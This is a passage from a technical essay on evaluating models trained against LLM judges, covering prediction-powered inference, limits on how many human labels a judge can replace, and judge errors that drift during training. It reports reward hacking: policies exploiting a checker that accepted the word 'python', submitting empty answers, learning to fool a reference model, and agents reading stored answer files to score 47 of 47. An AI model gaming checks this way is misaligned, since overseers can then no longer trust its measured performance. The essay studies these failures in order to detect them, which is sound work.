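The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge grades both policies' answers to a large set of items, and people grade the answers to a random subset. Developers calculate the measured gain on the large set, then subtract the change in the judge's error, which they estimate from the subset. Suppose the measured gain is 6 points over 10,000 items. On the 1,000 items that people also graded, the judge overrates the old policy by 8 points and the new one by 12. Its error has grown by 4 points, so the estimated true gain is 6 − 4, or 2 points.

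This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes it noisy. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when they match the truth poorly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for judges that accept or reject, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance achievable in large samples without further assumptions.

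How much it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. If the judge can grade unlimited items, developers need 1 − ρ² times the usual number of labels. With a correlation of 0.7 that is 0.51, or about half. When the judge grades only N items, rearranging a formula from Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives

labels needed = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N),

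where n* is the number of labels needed without a judge. To replace 1,000 labels at a correlation of 0.7, developers need 675 labels if the judge grades 2,000 items and 536 if it grades 10,000.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated win rates between pairs of models and needed at most 12.2 percent fewer human labels with an off-the-shelf judge and 24.8 percent fewer with a fine-tuned one. These savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. Adding judges may not help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 was, by one measure, equivalent to only about two independent votes.

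Training against the judge can remove most of an already modest correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The acceptance rates in Zhou's main experiment imply that this correlation was about 0.28 before training and less than 0.1 afterward. Using the judge's verdicts could have reduced the number of labels needed to measure accuracy by about 8 percent for the original model, but by less than 1 percent for the trained model. Measuring a gain depends instead on the correlation between the true change and the change in the judge's score on each item, which could be lower still.

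With few labels, a weak judge can make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues proved in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that, for normally distributed scores, PPI++ beats using the n labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). With 102 labels, the threshold is 0.1.

### Why a judge no better than the policy saves at most half

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit that applies directly to many self-judging loops. If a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers it grades are right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many items it grades.

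A good policy leaves few wrong answers to find, so even a small number of mistaken verdicts can obscure them. Suppose a policy is right 90 percent of the time, and consider three judges whose verdicts are also right 90 percent of the time:

| Judge | Largest share of labels saved |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0% |
| Misses half the wrong answers and rejects equally many right ones | 20% |
| Catches every wrong answer but rejects equally many right ones | 44% |

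A judge's rate of agreement with people, which developers often cite as evidence of its quality, is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels it can replace.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample of items and that the estimate is right on average. It also treats the judge as a black box, without using the content of each question. A second theorem extends the limit to judges that give probabilities, provided developers use PPI. Both theorems concern the accuracy of one policy, not the gain between two policies.

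Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with then-leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Judges that could only accept or reject an answer saved less than half the labels, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that could express uncertainty saved more, but still less than half for models at or near the frontier.

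A judge that is clearly better than the policy can exceed the limit. Under the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could save up to three quarters of the labels. An amplified judge might achieve this, and so might a plain copy on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Developers can also choose which items people grade. In Kim's calculations, assigning more human labels to the kinds of item that the judge graded badly reduced the number needed by up to 12.9 percent. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding which items to send to a costly grader, which can help when the cheap grader is much less reliable on some items than on others. Dorner and colleagues found that even with separate samples for different kinds of item, using a judge rarely saved more than half the human labels at the frontier.

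### Why each policy needs its own correction

It is tempting to measure the judge's mistakes once and apply the same correction in every later round. Solving the earlier pass-rate formula for accuracy, with f and m again the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, gives

accuracy = (pass rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

This estimate works only while f and m stay the same. After training, Zhou's judge passed about 92 percent of all answers. Combining that pass rate with f and m from before training (65.1 percent and about 4 percent) gives an estimated accuracy of 86 percent, but the true accuracy was about 20 percent.

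Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same problem with two unrelated models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, Gemma's estimated deficit grew to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

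PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true value. On Gemma's answers, this judge accepted right answers only 9 points more often than wrong ones. On mathematics, where the judge was better, the PPI++ interval included the true difference. Developers should therefore report how well the judge separates right from wrong answers for each policy, and treat even corrected estimates with caution when it separates them poorly.

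### The kind of error matters more than the rate

A judge with a low error rate before training can still be unsafe to train against. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including answer-matching programs, unit tests and judge models. They conclude that the harm from these errors depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

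If errors are random, right answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, so training usually still improves the model, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30 percent of questions.

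A checker's mistake is more dangerous when the policy can trigger it, because each reward makes the trigger more common. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also described in the review, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when trained with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it had too little advantage over answering correctly.

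Some consistent errors fall between these cases. When the reference answers were the model's own common mistakes, accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong references increased. In another study, faulty tests for computer programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged.

An audit before training can miss a dangerous trigger that rarely appears in the policy's answers at that point. If the trigger appears in one answer in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of including it. A training run that samples 500,000 answers will produce it about 50 times, and can reinforce it each time.

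Chance also affects whether a policy learns to exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against the same kind of judge that differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. An audit of the judge before training could not have predicted which five runs would collapse.

The review found little direct evidence on how error rates change during reinforcement learning, although Zhou's experiment is one clear case. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

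Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. They also recommend plotting a trusted reward beside the training reward, reporting results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and testing several random seeds and more than one model family.

Another recommendation is to include a run with random rewards. In one study, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved. An anchor can thus show that accuracy rose without showing that the judge's verdicts caused the increase.

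### Checks that no model can overrule

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a judge's verdict should be only advisory, and that fixed rules should determine whether a change is accepted. The evidence comes from several months of running systems that rewrite an AI agent's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. Like training, these systems keep whatever raises a score, though they do not change the model's weights.

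In one case, a rewrite replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring program silently substituted a 3 out of 5 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version. Checking that the output was readable would have prevented this selection.

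In another case, agents found stored copies of the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1 percent. Wahi noticed because one of the 47 cases was faulty and no agent could have passed it without cheating. The system now deliberately includes such impossible cases, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Over about 50 rounds of rewriting, the fixed rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the automatic checks and a model's review, but testing on actual cases showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

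The study is small. Its ten test sets have between 9 and 100 cases, all the models come from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi's best evidence of true gain is a test in which the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case.

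Fixed rules can also be inaccurate. One of Wahi's rules rejected correct quotations from contracts because they left out standard wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker was an ordinary program, and models learned to pass it by listing the expected labels instead of finding the underlying rule. A fixed rule can't become more lenient from round to round, but a model can still learn in training to exploit what the rule doesn't test.

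### Where anchors fail

Many tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, have no trusted answer. The best available check may be experts with more time and better sources than the judge, but they can disagree or share the policy's mistakes. Using a stronger model instead is risky. In one study in the review, policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the separate model the researchers used as the standard of truth.

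Even answer keys contain errors. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong at random, and neither policy tends to give the same wrong answers, a true gain of 2 points will be measured as 1.9. The problem is much worse if the errors match the policy's false beliefs, because correcting one of those beliefs then lowers the score.

Questions can also leak into training. According to Gupta and Joshi, when shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, one Qwen mathematics model could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Questions written after the developers collected the training data are safer. Keeping the anchor out of the training files isn't enough if an agent can find the answers on a disk or the internet.

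An anchor becomes less independent each time developers base a decision on it. Suppose they save 16 checkpoints with the same true accuracy and keep the one that scores highest. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the winner will look about 1.8 points better than average by luck alone. This is the best-of-16 effect described earlier, with the anchor as the judge. Wahi saw something similar when tuning a judge on 15 human-scored code directories. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80 percent of those directories, but for only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. A second anchor that developers use only once, at the end, gives an estimate free of this bias.

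The hardest limit to overcome is that people can label easy items more reliably than hard ones, which are where developers most need a judge. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge wrongly rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent on the hardest quarter. A correction based on the easy items would have been badly wrong for the hard ones. Developers can group labeled items by difficulty and see whether the gain shrinks as items get harder, but this does not show what happens on items too hard for them to label.

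Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one study of training on majority votes, models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7 percent, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

### What to measure in each round

1. **True gain:** the accuracy of π_0, π_(t−1) and π_t on the same hidden items, with margins of error and counts of the items gained and lost, grouped by difficulty.
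2. **Measured gain:** J_t's scores for π_(t−1) and π_t on those items, kept out of training, to show how much its error changed.
3. **Judge mistakes:** the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, using fresh answers from π_t, along with a reading of some wrong answers that passed.
4. **Judge drift:** the scores that J_t and J_(t+1) give to the same saved answers.
5. **Older opponents:** for tasks without an answer key, blind human comparisons of π_t with policies from several rounds earlier.
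6. **Leaks:** the results on a few impossible items, which no honest policy should pass.
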